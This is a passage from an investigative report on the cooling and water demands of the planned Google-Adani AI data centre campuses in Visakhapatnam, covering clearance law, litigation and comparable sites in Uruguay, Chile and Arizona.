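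In its 21 August statement, *AP IT Minister’s Defence of Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Human Rights Forum argued that telling residents a separate pipe protects them, as the state has done, is to "confuse the plumbing with the politics of water". Lokesh points out that about 3,000 TMC of Godavari water flows into the sea each year, but the group replied that this does not make the water available to industry. It asked how much the state had formally reserved for data centres, who would pay for the pipelines and what would happen in a drought.

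The group is right that a separate pipe does not provide a separate source of water. When a shared source fails, the state has to decide whose supply to cut, and in August 2026 officials chose to cut off industry. Such a cut would be a nuisance for an air-cooled campus, since about 115 tankers a day could carry all the fresh water that the three sites requested. Cooling towers for 1 GW would need some 6,700 tankers a day. Air cooling therefore protects Google from droughts as well as reducing demand on the city's water.

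The hub hardly depends on the Polavaram project. If the project were late, the campuses could take 0.69 MLD from the existing industrial supply, which is more than 250 times as large. Most of the other planned data centres could not do this.

### The 20-year guarantee

At a meeting that Reuters attended, the non-profit group Green Visakha objected that the government had promised the Google project "guaranteed" water for 20 years. The state's order for a different data centre, which the conglomerate Reliance plans at Bhogapuram, uses similar wording. According to TelecomLive's *Andhra Pradesh clears over 800 acres*, the state will "facilitate guaranteed water provision" to that centre for 20 years through two government departments and its industrial infrastructure corporation. Reliance will pay the cost, and the corporation will study a jointly owned desalination plant.

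A separate order sets out the incentives for Google's subsidiary, Raiden. It is unclear whether that order contains the same clause or whether Green Visakha attributed Reliance's terms to Google.

The difference matters little if the guarantee covers 0.69 MLD, but it would matter much more if there were no upper limit, because a campus could then install evaporative cooling later and still expect the state to supply the water. Even a small guarantee could change who loses water first in a drought. The published wording of Reliance's order includes neither a volume nor a rule for shortages, and "facilitate" may be a weaker commitment than "guaranteed" suggests.

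### The estimate for all the data centres

The estimate that Lokesh gave the assembly, 3 TMC a year for 6.5 GW, is equivalent to about 57 per cent of the city's present supply:

3 × 28.3 million cubic metres ÷ 365 ≈ 233 MLD

At full load, that is 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the rate for full evaporative cooling. South First's *Andhra Minister Nara Lokesh claims ‘misinformation campaign’ against data centres* (2026) gives a fuller account of the speech, in which Lokesh mentioned air cooling, but as something he had seen at an Intel data centre in California.

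Viswanathan confirmed to The News Minute that the estimate assumed water cooling. He said 6.5 GW would need 3.25 TMC with water cooling, which is half a TMC (about 39 MLD) per gigawatt. Because Google was switching to air cooling and Reliance planned to desalinate seawater, he expected the other data centres to need around 2 TMC.

His subtraction also shows that the state assumes a 1 GW Google hub. At half a TMC per gigawatt, Reliance's planned 1.5 GW would need 0.75 TMC and a 1 GW Google hub would need 0.5 TMC, leaving exactly 2 TMC. If the hub were 2.5 GW, as in the clearance papers, 1.25 TMC would remain.

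The campaign Stop Dirty Data Centers lists about 7.9 GW of live projects, counting Google's sites at 2.5 GW. Counting those sites at 1 GW instead would bring the list to 6.4 GW, very close to the state's total. The campaign and the state therefore seem to be counting much the same projects and to differ mainly on the size of the Google hub.

Officials have given different figures for the amount of water. The Human Rights Forum says that Lokesh had earlier spoken of only 1 TMC. According to Telangana Today, the chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, put the amount at 3.5 TMC for all the data centres, and The News Minute reports that he later put it at 5 TMC for five of them. At the state's rate, 5 TMC would be enough for 10 GW of water-cooled computers. The estimates of 3, 3.25 and 3.5 TMC could all be roundings of one calculation, but 1 and 5 TMC could not.

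### How the other data centres would be cooled

The campaign's list has about 3.9 GW of planned data centres besides those of Google and Reliance. The largest are 1 GW each, one by the energy company ReNew and one by TCS with OpenAI. Sify and Meta plan 600 MW over two sites, AM Intelligence Labs 512 MW, and RMZ and Colt 486 MW. The list also includes a 200 MW Adani site at Madhurawada, which is separate from the three campuses with Google and is not covered by Google's promise of air cooling.

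The state's remaining 2 TMC allows half a TMC for each gigawatt in this group, so the state assumes that all of these data centres will be water-cooled, though the developers may still choose another method. The head of Sify has spoken of closed-loop chillers, but these can still use cooling towers.

If the assumption is right, these sites would use about 155 million litres a day (MLD), or 38 per cent of the city's present supply. That is nearly as much as the 182 MLD that existing industry needs, so the sites could not rely on the current system if the Polavaram project were late. Google's decision to use air cooling lowers the state's original estimate of water use by about 15 per cent.

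Reliance's plan also suggests water cooling. An air-cooled site would not need a desalination plant, because its toilets and gardens use so little water. Lokesh told the assembly that a company was building a desalination plant with a capacity of 100 MLD. He did not name the company, but the plant would be large enough for Reliance, whose 1.5 GW would need about 60 MLD for cooling towers.

On the coast, water cooling with desalinated seawater can take less electricity than air cooling. Desalination typically uses 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so 60 MLD would need about 9 MW. In the earlier worked example, air-cooled chillers used an average of 35 MW more than water-cooled ones for each gigawatt of computers, or about 50 MW more for 1.5 GW. But a desalination plant is expensive to build, and it discharges brine that can harm sea life near the outlet. It would suit Rambilli, which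 is close to the sea, better than Tarluvada or Adavivaram. GVMC is also considering a desalination plant at Appikonda for the city, according to Andhrajyothy's *నీటి భద్రతకు ప్రణాళిక* (2026).

### What air cooling cannot change at Mudasarlova

The Adavivaram-Mudasarlova campus is about 120 metres from the Mudasarlova reservoir. With cooling towers, its 512 MW of capacity would need about 20 million litres of water a day, more than four times what the reservoir usually yields. Air cooling removes that demand but does not alter how the buildings, roads and cut slopes change the flow of rain into the reservoir.

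The critics' main claim is that the site lies in the reservoir's catchment, the land whose rain drains into it. The Human Rights Forum describes the campus as "virtually within" the catchment and says work on the land began in February 2026, four months before the clearance. Forum members who visited on 18 May reported cleared trees and altered ground, according to The News Minute. B. Gangarao, a former city councillor from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), alleged in Deccan Chronicle that the project had also taken seven acres inside the catchment that were not part of its official allotment.

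Sarma told the September convention that the campus was likely to block streams that flow into the reservoir from the Simhachalam and Kambalakonda hills. In Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google’s India AI hub*, he argued that clearing trees lets soil wash into a reservoir, so it can hold less water. He also said that the data centre would take a lot of water from the reservoir, but the state has since ruled that out.

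The state told Reuters that the activists' concerns were "incorrect and misleading", but offered to put right any that proved legitimate. Google said the project would comply with the law and protect local water through air cooling. PTI's sources said no wastewater would enter the reservoir. These replies cover the water the campus would take from the reservoir and the sewage it might release, but not what would happen to the streams and storm water.

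Rain running off the undeveloped site could have supplied roughly 12 per cent of the reservoir's usual yield, assuming the whole site drains into it. The site covers 166 acres (67 hectares), and Visakhapatnam gets about a metre of rain in a typical year. If 30 per cent of that rain ran off the land, about 200,000 cubic metres a year would have flowed downhill. Blocked streams could reduce the reservoir's inflow by more than this, because they also carry rain from the hills above.

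Roofs and roads shed more rain than soil does, so the built campus could send more water to the reservoir than the land did before. But the water would arrive in faster surges and could carry oil, rubber dust and spilled diesel meant for the backup generators. Draining all the storm water away from the reservoir would protect it from pollution but deprive it of water. Settling ponds and oil traps, with separate channels for clean water from the hills, could largely resolve this conflict if they were large enough for monsoon storms.

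The risk of silt is greatest during construction, while the slopes are bare. Steep construction land can lose 100 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year. At that rate, 67 hectares would lose about 5,000 cubic metres, enough to fill two Olympic pools. Silt fences and quick replanting would keep much of this soil out of the reservoir.

Buildings and paving also reduce how much rain soaks into the ground. Going by the CGWB's figures for the district, rainfall adds about 75 millimetres of water a year to the aquifers. If buildings and paving covered the entire site, the aquifers would lose about 50,000 cubic metres of this water a year, or 140 a day. That is more than half the 246 cubic metres of fresh water a day that the developer requested for this campus. Gardens and recharge pits would reduce the loss, and the rocky slopes probably absorbed less rain than the district average even before construction.

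The reservoir's low level in 2026 is not evidence of damage by the project, because the monsoon failed and larger reservoirs far from the construction also fell. In July the water stood only 3 feet above its minimum level, and by September The News Minute described the reservoir as nearly dry. Mudasarlova was already low a year earlier, at 35 per cent of its range. To detect an effect from the campus, engineers would have to compare how much water the reservoir gains from similar storms before and after construction.

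The possible loss is small for the city as a whole, since Mudasarlova provides only about 1 per cent of its usual supply. It matters more to places such as Arilova, which have few alternatives when the larger sources fail.

The Human Rights Forum raises the same concern at Tarluvada, where builders are cutting into a hill whose streams, it says, feed the Gambheeram reservoir. That reservoir yields even less than Mudasarlova, and the Tarluvada site is larger, at 267 acres. The two sites were approved separately, so neither approval required an assessment of their combined effects on the city's two smallest reservoirs.

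## What would hold the companies to the plan

No published permit condition, contract or court order requires the Visakhapatnam campuses to use air cooling. The companies could probably add evaporative cooling later without a new environmental clearance. Their water connections may be a bigger obstacle, because a pipe sized for toilets and gardens can't supply cooling towers.

### How the state cleared the campuses

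India's Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Notification of 2006 lists the types of project that need environmental clearance. The union environment ministry decides on Category A projects, and state authorities decide on Category B. Category B1 projects need a full impact assessment, while B2 projects are exempt from both the full assessment and a public hearing.

Data centres have no entry of their own on the list. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior environment minister, told parliament on 6 August 2026 that they come under the entries for buildings, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*. Item 8(a) covers building projects with a built-up area under 150,000 square metres, and item 8(b) covers larger ones.

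The site companies filed applications for all three campuses under item 8(a), in Category B2. The state's expert appraisal committee discussed the Tarluvada and Rambilli applications one day after the companies filed them, and the SEIAA cleared both campuses eight days later.

| Site | Applied | Cleared | Built-up area (square metres) | Distance to Kambalakonda sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 9 April 2026 | 18 April 2026 | about 149,000 | 1.53 km |
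| Rambilli | 9 April 2026 | 18 April 2026 | about 149,000 | no figure given |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | by 19 May 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 122,859 | 0.75–0.86 km |

Under item 8(a), a data centre goes through the same procedure as an office park with the same floor area, but floor area is a poor measure of a data centre's effects. In its May letter, the Human Rights Forum objected that item 8(a) left power, cooling water, diesel emissions and waste heat out of the appraisal.

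The stated floor areas of Tarluvada and Rambilli are also within 1 per cent of the limit for item 8(a). The Adavivaram campus would have 512 MW in 122,859 square metres, or about 4.2 kilowatts per square metre. At that density, 1 GW would need about 240,000 square metres. Either the two larger campuses will be much denser, or their stated floor areas cover only a first phase. If those campuses need more floor area, the companies will have to apply again, and the authority could then ask how they plan to cool the buildings.

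The state government backed the data centres. On 17 April, the day before the first two clearances, it issued an order promising to "facilitate" any clearance the three sites needed from the wildlife sanctuary, according to The News Minute. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired civil servant who has challenged the clearances, told the outlet that chief ministers nominate the members of state authorities, which "by-and-large aren't very independent". The committee had little time to study two proposals of 1 GW each, though this does not prove that its appraisal was careless.

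### What the permits require

The April clearances came with few conditions, according to The News Minute, and none of those reported concerns the cooling method. They are conditions for ordinary buildings, such as following the rules on solid and electronic waste, treating effluent, planting trees along the approach roads and installing solar energy systems on a third of the roof. If the Tarluvada buildings had two floors, a third of their roof would hold about 5 MW of panels, for a campus of 1 GW.

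The clearances don't appear to cap water use either. The Tarluvada order that Mongabay India obtained gives no figure for it, and the published accounts of the Adavivaram order mention no cap. The Human Rights Forum's statement of 27 April listed the sites' true water demand among the questions that nobody had asked.

Singh gave parliament a more reassuring description of the clearance process, saying it considers the availability of fresh water, a water balance report and the reuse of greywater, and prescribes safeguards. But if a developer declares no cooling system, its water balance will cover only people and gardens. Sudha Murty, the MP who put the question, had also asked about ways to track water efficiency. Singh pointed to existing pollution laws, a working group and government guidelines from 2023, which recommend treated water for cooling wherever feasible but don't require air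 cooling.

### Whether a later switch would need a new permit

The Ministry of Environment and Forests' *EIA Notification 2006* requires a company to get clearance before expanding or modernising a project if this involves "capacity addition with change in process and or technology". Replacing dry coolers with cooling towers would change the technology but would not by itself add floor area or computers, so the rule, read literally, would not apply.

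Indian clearances often have a standard condition requiring the developer to return to the authority if the project departs from its application. It is unclear whether these clearances do. Even if they do, the condition might not protect air cooling, because the Adavivaram plan doesn't describe a cooling system, and a switch to water cooling might therefore not count as a departure. The authority's best argument that it did would be the increase in water use, from 307 cubic metres a day to about 20,000.

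An operator is more likely to add sprays to its dry coolers for hot weather than to switch completely to evaporative cooling. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of the incentive. At 1 GW, evaporative cooling would save about 21 kilowatt-hours for each cubic metre of water, averaged over the year, and about 37 on a 34°C afternoon. If electricity cost 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour, a cubic metre of water would be worth about 150 rupees to the operator on average and 260 on the hot afternoon.

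Before the 2026 shortage, tankers in one district sold water for about 250 rupees per cubic metre, and piped industrial water usually costs much less. Spraying could therefore pay for itself in hot weather, not counting the cost of the equipment.

### The rule on projects within 10 kilometres of a sanctuary

The critics' main legal argument is that the state authority had no power to clear the campuses near Kambalakonda. It has three steps:

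1. The 2006 notification contains a "General Condition", which Sarma quotes in his letters to the ministry. A Category B project becomes Category A if any part of it is within 10 km of certain places, including areas protected under the Wildlife (Protection) Act.
2. Kambalakonda is a protected area. The developer's own plan puts the Adavivaram campus 0.86 km from its boundary, while an appeal against the clearance gives 750 metres. The Tarluvada clearance gives 1.53 km for that site's first phase.
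3. The union ministry should therefore have appraised both campuses, with a full impact assessment and a public hearing.

The argument is weaker for Rambilli. Sarma lists six forests near that site, but the condition he quotes does not mention reserved forests. He also cites a groundwater board finding that local groundwater is critically polluted, but the condition covers areas that the Central Pollution Control Board has notified as critically polluted.

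The state told Reuters, in a report carried by Oman Observer, that the site is farther from the sanctuary than the law requires. The state was probably referring to the eco-sensitive zone, a strip around the sanctuary where the law restricts development. The developer's plan puts the Adavivaram site 0.45 km outside that zone. This does not answer the critics, because the 10 km rule measures distance from the sanctuary itself. That rule determines who appraises a project, not whether anyone may build there.

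The state's better answer is that the rule no longer applies to item 8(a). The Government of India first exempted building projects from the General Condition in December 2014, and its amendment to item 8 that year records that nobody objected during the 60-day consultation. In March 2024 the Kerala High Court quashed the exemption. The National Green Tribunal (NGT), India's environmental court, then held that the General Condition did apply to items 8(a) and 8(b), as the judgment in *Confederation of Real Estate Developers Association of India v Union of India* recounts.

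The ministry responded with a new notification on 29 January 2025. It leaves state authorities to appraise building projects "regardless of their proximity to protected areas", according to Shukla, Saboo and Bhalerao in *Supreme Court holds State authorities responsible for grant of environmental clearances*. The environmental group Vanashakti challenged the notification, and the Supreme Court of India upheld it on 5 August 2025 in *Vanashakti versus Union of India* (2025).

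The state cleared the three campuses in 2026, so the 10 km rule did not remove its authority to decide, provided that item 8(a) was the right entry. Neither Sarma's letters nor the Human Rights Forum's May letter mentions the 2025 notification or the judgment. The Forum accused the developer of a "material misstatement" for answering "No" when the application form asked whether the General Condition applied, but "No" was probably correct under the 2025 rules.

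The same judgment makes it harder for the critics to argue that a data centre of this size is not a "building and construction" project. According to Verdictum, the court struck out a note that had exempted industrial and educational buildings from item 8(a), because it saw no reason to treat them differently from other buildings. Industrial buildings therefore belong under item 8(a), where the minister places data centres.

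In the critics' favour, ordinary industrial buildings do not have 354 diesel generators and 2,520 cubic metres of fuel storage, the combined total for Tarluvada and Rambilli. But the 2006 list has no obviously better entry for data centres. In its April statement, the Human Rights Forum conceded that "the legal letter may have been followed" and asked the ministry to create a separate category for them. The real gap is in the law, and that request addresses it more directly than the dispute over 10 km does.

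### One project with three permits

Sarma also objects that the authority appraised one project in parts. Together, the three campuses have a built-up area of about 421,000 square metres, nearly three times the limit for item 8(a). As a single project, they would have come under item 8(b) and might have needed a full impact assessment, though the state authority would still have made the decision.

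The authority can reasonably reply that the sites are tens of kilometres apart and belong to separate companies. A law about buildings does not obviously require it to count them together. Sarma's stronger, practical point is that the campuses depend on the same regional water system and no one has assessed their combined effects.

Air cooling weakens this point for water, but not for electricity or diesel exhaust.

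### The cases in the High Court and the tribunal

Bolisetty Satyanarayana, who leads the water conservation group Jal Biradari, has challenged the project in the Andhra Pradesh High Court. His petition seeks to cancel the land allotment and the environmental clearance, as The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026) reported on 1 July. The court moved the hearing from 2 September to 24 August after Satyanarayana argued that delay could irreparably damage drinking water sources, according to Deccan Chronicle's *High Court Advances Hearing Over Data Centres Near Kambalakonda Sanctuary* (2026).

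At that hearing, a bench led by Chief Justice Lisa Gill declined to halt the work. It told the state to make sure construction had every permission it needed, and asked for one response from all the departments involved, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances*. Pratap (2026) reported in *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* that the state's lawyer said the state was exercising "care and caution" to protect the environment.

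Part of the case concerns 160 acres of temple land. Satyanarayana says the state could not transfer it without the court's permission. The state replies that the temple has only leased the land to the state's industrial infrastructure corporation, for about 260 million rupees a year.

Two of Satyanarayana's other arguments bear on cooling. The first is that the clearance covers constructing the building but not operating a data centre. This is partly right, since the reported conditions include little about operation, but pollution laws also regulate a working site. The second is that Google's name does not appear in the clearances, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra HC seeks clarity on clearances*. An official enforcing the permits would therefore have to act against the Adani subsidiaries that hold them, not against Google.

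The case was still open on 14 September, when the latest report on it was published (Verma 2026, *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*). At least two other petitions in the same court concern cheap land for technology companies. The Hans India's *HC questions free land allotment to Adani firms* describes one about the original 480 acres. A member of parliament brought the other against the state's wider land policy, and the court refused interim orders in that case on 11 March, according to The News Minute's *YSRCP MP files PIL challenging AP govt's low cost land allotments*.

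The Human Rights Forum had filed three cases at the NGT by August, all demanding a halt to the project. Boddu Ganga Rao has separately appealed against the Adavivaram clearance, citing the 10 km rule and arguing that construction could block seven streams that feed the reservoir. He also challenges a forest officer's permission of 8 May to clear growth across 160 acres. The tribunal asked the union government to respond and set the next hearing for 26 October, according to Thyagarajan. No report of that hearing appears to have been published.

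The forest arguments do not depend on the 10 km rule and may be stronger. The Tarluvada clearance states that nearly 90 per cent of the site falls within the Pedda Chukka Konda Reserve Forest, but disregards this because a Survey of India map shows no forest there. The local forest officer did not object. Sarma argues that a map alone cannot determine whether land is legally forest, and that the project needed separate approval under forest law. If a court agreed, it could stop construction regardless of the cooling system.

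Recent results at the tribunal are discouraging for the opponents. Hindustan Times' *0% success rate for environmental parties in NGT appeals from Jan-June* (2026) reports on a study of 119 appeals that the tribunal decided in the first half of 2026. Environmental parties won none of their appeals, while industry, developers and property owners succeeded in 58.8 per cent of theirs. The cases differ too much for these figures to predict the outcome of any one appeal.

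No published account shows anyone arguing about the cooling method in court. Ganga Rao's appeal concerns water, electricity and noise, and Satyanarayana's petition concerns water and electricity. The Human Rights Forum complained about the missing cooling system in its letter to the appraisal committee, so it may have repeated the complaint in its own cases.

Even if the opponents won, a court might cancel a clearance or order a new appraisal without requiring air cooling. The litigation could still help if the developer told a court in a sworn statement that the campuses would never evaporate water for cooling, because the plan would then be much harder to abandon.

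### Protests and calls for a pause

Opponents have also tried to stop the project through public pressure. In August, activists and children marched in Visakhapatnam with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA", as reported in Outlook Business' *Google's $15 bn data centre in Andhra Pradesh faces environmental pushback*.

In its June statement, the Human Rights Forum demanded a cumulative assessment of all existing and proposed projects in the region before the state considered any more clearances, which would amount to a moratorium on new approvals. Speakers at a Green Visakha meeting said they supported investment but wanted a similar review before the projects went ahead, according to Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push* (2026).

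The movement had its clearest success in local elections on 4 and 5 November. Meenakshi and Singaravel (2026) reported in *From US midterms to AP local body polls* that two farmers won seats in Bhogapuram by campaigning against the data centre Reliance plans there. The result does not directly affect the Google campuses, and the state has not agreed to a pause.

### The water connection and the pollution board

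Limiting the size of the industrial water connection could hold the companies to the plan without anyone having to win a lawsuit. Cooling towers at 1 GW would need almost 60 times the fresh water requested for all three campuses, so a small pipe could not supply them. A meter would reveal a switch to cooling towers within a day, and it would also detect heavy spraying.

A meter measures only the water that passes through it, and an operator could also use tankers, borewells, treated sewage or, at Rambilli, seawater. Tankers are impractical for cooling towers at this scale. Visakhapatnam district has the least available groundwater in the state, 2.12 TMC in April 2026 according to Mongabay India, and cooling towers at 1 GW would use a quarter of that in a year. An operator could more realistically avoid the meter by using treated sewage.

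The state would run the connection, and it is also the project's main supporter. It has not published the size of the pipes or promised to release meter readings. Residents could request the readings under India's Right to Information Act, but it would be simpler for the state to publish a monthly figure.

The state pollution control board could make the limit legally binding. Singh told parliament that these boards set standards for water use and wastewater discharge under the Water Act of 1974, and enforce that law and the Air Act of 1981. Industrial sites generally need a board's consent before they start operating, and must renew it. The board could cap each campus's water use at the volume in its application, require public meter readings and ban evaporative cooling. It could also limit fan noise, because the Air Act covers noise.

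This seems the best legal route, since it would bind the site companies directly and the campuses are not due to open until 2028. The board has given no sign yet that it plans to use this route, and it is a state agency too.

### Contracts and company reports

Google's contract with AdaniConneX probably specifies the cooling system, because a customer spending billions of dollars would want to know how its chips will stay cool. Google could enforce such a term or agree to change it. Residents normally could not enforce the contract because they are not a party to it, and they can't read it. The Human Rights Forum has asked for the commercial arrangements to be made public.

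In August the state approved significant changes to its land sale agreements for Tarluvada and Rambilli, according to Deccan Chronicle, so it was able to reopen their terms after the clearances. It could have asked for air cooling in return, but the reported changes include no such condition. The incentives, worth up to 220 billion rupees, give the state more leverage. If it tied part of them to metered water use, breaking the promise would cost the companies money.

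Company reporting is the weakest of these methods, though it could reveal a switch away from air cooling. Google's annual environmental reports list the water withdrawn, discharged and consumed at individual data centre locations. The lists have generally covered sites that Google owns and operates, so they might leave out the Visakhapatnam campuses. Google also says most of its fresh water comes from sources at low risk of depletion, but Mongabay India found no further information on those sources.

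If Google did list the campuses, an annual total would be enough to detect regular spraying. Running full evaporative cooling at 1 GW for 200 hours would add about 330 million litres, more than doubling the campuses' planned annual use. Outsiders could not calculate the water used per kilowatt-hour, because Google does not disclose the power capacity of individual sites. But water use for toilets and gardens hardly depends on computing load, so such a jump would be difficult to explain as growth in computing. Google would publish the figures only months after each hot season.

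## Where data centres chose air cooling before

Google switched at least three earlier projects from evaporative cooling to air cooling: Canelones in Uruguay, Cerrillos in Chile and Mesa in Arizona. Only Mesa is running, and published accounts of it give no measured water or electricity use. The three cases are better evidence of why Google makes this change, and what people object to afterwards, than of how well the cooling works.

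### Canelones, Uruguay

In 2020, Google announced a data centre in Canelones, next to Uruguay's capital, Montevideo. It would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day for cooling, as much as 55,000 people use at home, according to The Guardian (2023). Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, had to take legal action to get that figure from the environment ministry. BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble* reports that the ministry appealed a court order to publish the project's water use, claiming the information was a trade secret.

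Uruguay then suffered a severe drought, and by July 2023 Google and the government were struggling to agree on the project's water, according to Data Center Dynamics. The ministry refused a licence because of the water needed for cooling, forcing Google to redesign the project, according to BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter*. The new plan has air-cooled chillers. It also has one data centre instead of two and a third of the original capacity, as BNamericas reported when the ministry approved it.

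Most of the water saving came from cutting the project to a third of its original capacity, which saved about 5 million litres a day. Air cooling saved the other 2.5 million or so, which the smaller project would have needed with the original cooling.

The old plan's water allowance is close to the earlier calculation for cooling towers. Amenaza Roboto's *Google's Neighbors* (2026), an investigation by Uruguayan journalists who read the whole permit file, reports that the smaller site would use 560 million kilowatt-hours a year at full capacity. Three times that is about 4.6 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the original plan allowed about 1.65 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.7 in the earlier calculation. Both figures are design values, not measurements.

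The ministry spent six months reviewing the redesigned Canelones project, which would draw an average of 64 MW, and sent the developer four rounds of questions. The authority in Andhra Pradesh cleared Tarluvada and Rambilli in nine days, although each is meant to reach 1 GW.

Objections continued despite air cooling, and now concern noise and diesel exhaust. The developer's consultants studied the cooling equipment's low-frequency hum, which passes through walls and closed windows, at night at five homes 180 to 280 metres away. The ministry objected that the developer had proposed nothing to reduce the noise. It required measurements during each module's first month of operation, noise compliance within residential properties and a complaints procedure. The published accounts of the Visakhapatnam clearances mention no similar conditions.

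The site has 27 diesel generators. If they all ran at once, nitrogen dioxide could reach about 17 times the legal limit, according to the developer's own model. Tarluvada and Rambilli would have 354 generators between them.

Nobody modelled the waste heat at Canelones. Amenaza Roboto used satellite images to study a 12 MW data centre at Pando, also in Uruguay, and found that the surrounding area had warmed by 2°C since the centre was built. It attributed 17 per cent of this warming, about a third of a degree, to the servers and their cooling. Satellites measure the temperature of roofs and ground, which can differ a lot from air temperature, so the result can't be scaled up to estimate how much warmer the air around the Visakhapatnam campuses would be.

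Builders had almost finished the Canelones site in May 2026.

### Cerrillos, Chile

Google's project company received a permit in February 2020 for two data centre buildings in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Cooling towers would have used groundwater from three wells. The company modelled the effect of pumping up to 169 litres per second (14.6 million litres a day), according to the judgment by Chile's Second Environmental Court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024).

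The site would probably have used much less than that. Google's existing campus in Chile consumed 397 million litres of drinking water in 2023, or about 1.1 million a day, according to BNamericas.

The aquifer was already under so much strain that the state had stopped granting new rights to pump from it. On 31 January 2020 the national water agency said it could not rule out significant harm from the project, which would lower the water level by 60 centimetres. A week later, after the environmental assessment service asked it to clarify, the agency said the project seemed to have no effect because the previous holders of the water rights had presumably been using them. The project received its permit on 24 February.

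The municipality and a group of residents went to court. In February 2022 the company told the assessment service that it would replace the towers with air-cooled chillers and stop using the wells, and in June the service decided that the change needed no new assessment. The municipality then dropped its case because the project would no longer use groundwater. All the other claimants except Claudia Fuentes Lizama also withdrew.

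The court rejected the company's argument that Fuentes Lizama's complaint about water no longer mattered. The assessment service's decision had not changed the permit, so the judges reviewed the original plan with its towers and wells. They found that the assessment had left out the effect of climate change on the aquifer. In February 2024 they annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until the authorities completed a new assessment that took account of a possible change in the cooling.

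Newsday reported that Google halted the $200 million project that September. According to Knobloch in *Potential environmental impact*, the company withdrew the 2020 application and said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

The ruling has no force in India, but the municipality's decision is a warning for opponents in Visakhapatnam. The municipality dropped its case because the company promised air cooling, although the permit did not require it. The court could at least review the cooling towers, because the Chilean permit covered them. The plan for the Adavivaram-Mudasarlova campus describes no cooling system, so a judge there would have less to examine.

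### Mesa, Arizona

Google's data centre in Mesa, a desert city near Phoenix, came online in 2025 and was still partly under construction in June 2026, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026). Google told Axios that the site cools its chips with water in a closed loop and uses "air-based chillers" for the building. The outdoor equipment in Visakhapatnam is therefore more likely to include chillers too.

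Google and a state regulator describe the choice of cooling in Arizona differently. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Axios that evaporative cooling there "didn't align with our values". But Kevin Thompson, a member of the state's elected utility commission, said Google originally proposed evaporative cooling and then changed course. Both accounts can be true, since Google may have rejected evaporative cooling because of its values after looking more closely at the local water supply. Still, Townsend didn't mention the first proposal, which is a reason for some caution about Google's claim that water shaped the choice in Visakhapatnam "from the outset".

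Google was slow to explain the equipment in Mesa as well. When the project launched, a Google executive named Kava declined to say how the air cooling worked but said the company was trying to make it as cost-effective as water cooling, according to 12News. Google's *Our work to build a more sustainable future in Arizona* (Corio, 2024) said the site would use "air-cooled technology" but named no equipment. The Axios report that mentioned chillers came out after the site had opened.

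The temperature was approaching 42°C on the day Axios visited Mesa. This is well above Visakhapatnam's design temperature of 34°C and about the same as Kakinada's, so Google is already running air-cooled equipment in heat that the Visakhapatnam sites might face on their hottest afternoons. Workers in Mesa avoid preventive maintenance on outdoor equipment in the summer heat. In Visakhapatnam the monsoon follows the hot season, so the easiest months for that work are November to February.

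### Newer designs

In 2024, Microsoft began piloting a cooling system that evaporates no water, and it planned to use the system in new data centres from 2027, according to New Atlas. The label "zero-water evaporation" describes the system's design, not a measured water usage effectiveness (WUE).

Google has announced more air-cooled sites. AES will build clean power plants next to Google's planned data centre campus in Wilbarger County, Texas, according to ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*. Google said its agreements with energy companies would add more than 7,800 MW of generation and capacity in Texas. It has named no such plants for Visakhapatnam. In June 2026 Google also broke ground on an air-cooled site at Horndal in Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land. Air cooling is much easier in Sweden's climate, so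 Horndal will be a poor guide to Visakhapatnam.

Google has made air cooling part of its general policy since the dispute in Uruguay. It now says it considers water cooling for new data centres only where local water resources are "healthy and resilient". Under that policy, Visakhapatnam would have been a candidate for air cooling or recycled water even without protests.

### Google's water use

Google publishes the annual water use of its data centre locations. Its water-cooled data centres at The Dalles in Oregon used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 per cent of the city's total, according to Latitude Media. That is 5.7 million litres a day, or eight times the fresh water requested for all three Visakhapatnam campuses. Google became more open about its water use only after a legal dispute between the city and The Oregonian, a newspaper that wanted the figures.

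Without each site's electricity use, these totals can't show how much less water the air-cooled sites need for the same amount of computing.

Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres) of water across the company in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). This was 34 per cent more than in 2024, while electricity use rose by 37 per cent, so water use per kilowatt-hour fell by only about 2 per cent.

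Google's freshwater consumption also grew by about 37 per cent in 2025. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons that year, or 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption, which implies that it consumed about 9.9 billion. In 2024 it consumed 7.2 billion, according to Axios.

Google says a growing share of its data centres use air cooling. These totals are consistent with that, because new buildings take years to open and existing ones keep their cooling towers. But the change has not yet made much difference to the company's water use.

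### Google's estimate of the extra electricity

Bikash Koley, who heads Google's global infrastructure, told Axios that air cooling uses 10 per cent more energy than evaporative cooling on average, and roughly 20 per cent more on a hot day. If a site with 1 GW of computers used 1,100 MW with evaporative cooling, air cooling would add about 110 MW on average and 220 MW on a hot day. The earlier worked example for Visakhapatnam gave smaller increases, of 35 to 45 MW on average, depending on the coolant temperature, and about 125 MW on a 42°C afternoon.

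Koley's figure probably reflects less humid places, where evaporation works better. But Google has run both kinds of site, and the worked example leaves out fans and pumps, so 110 MW is a sensible high estimate.

110 MW comes to about 960 million kilowatt-hours a year, 1.7 times what the whole Canelones site would use at full capacity. That is still far too little for the water used at coal plants to cancel out the water saved on site.

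### How closely the cases match Visakhapatnam

| Site | Climate | Size | Cooling of the chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canelones | Mild | 64 MW on average at full capacity | Not stated | Almost finished in May 2026 |
| Cerrillos | Dry, with warm summers | $200 million project | Not stated | Halted in September 2024 |
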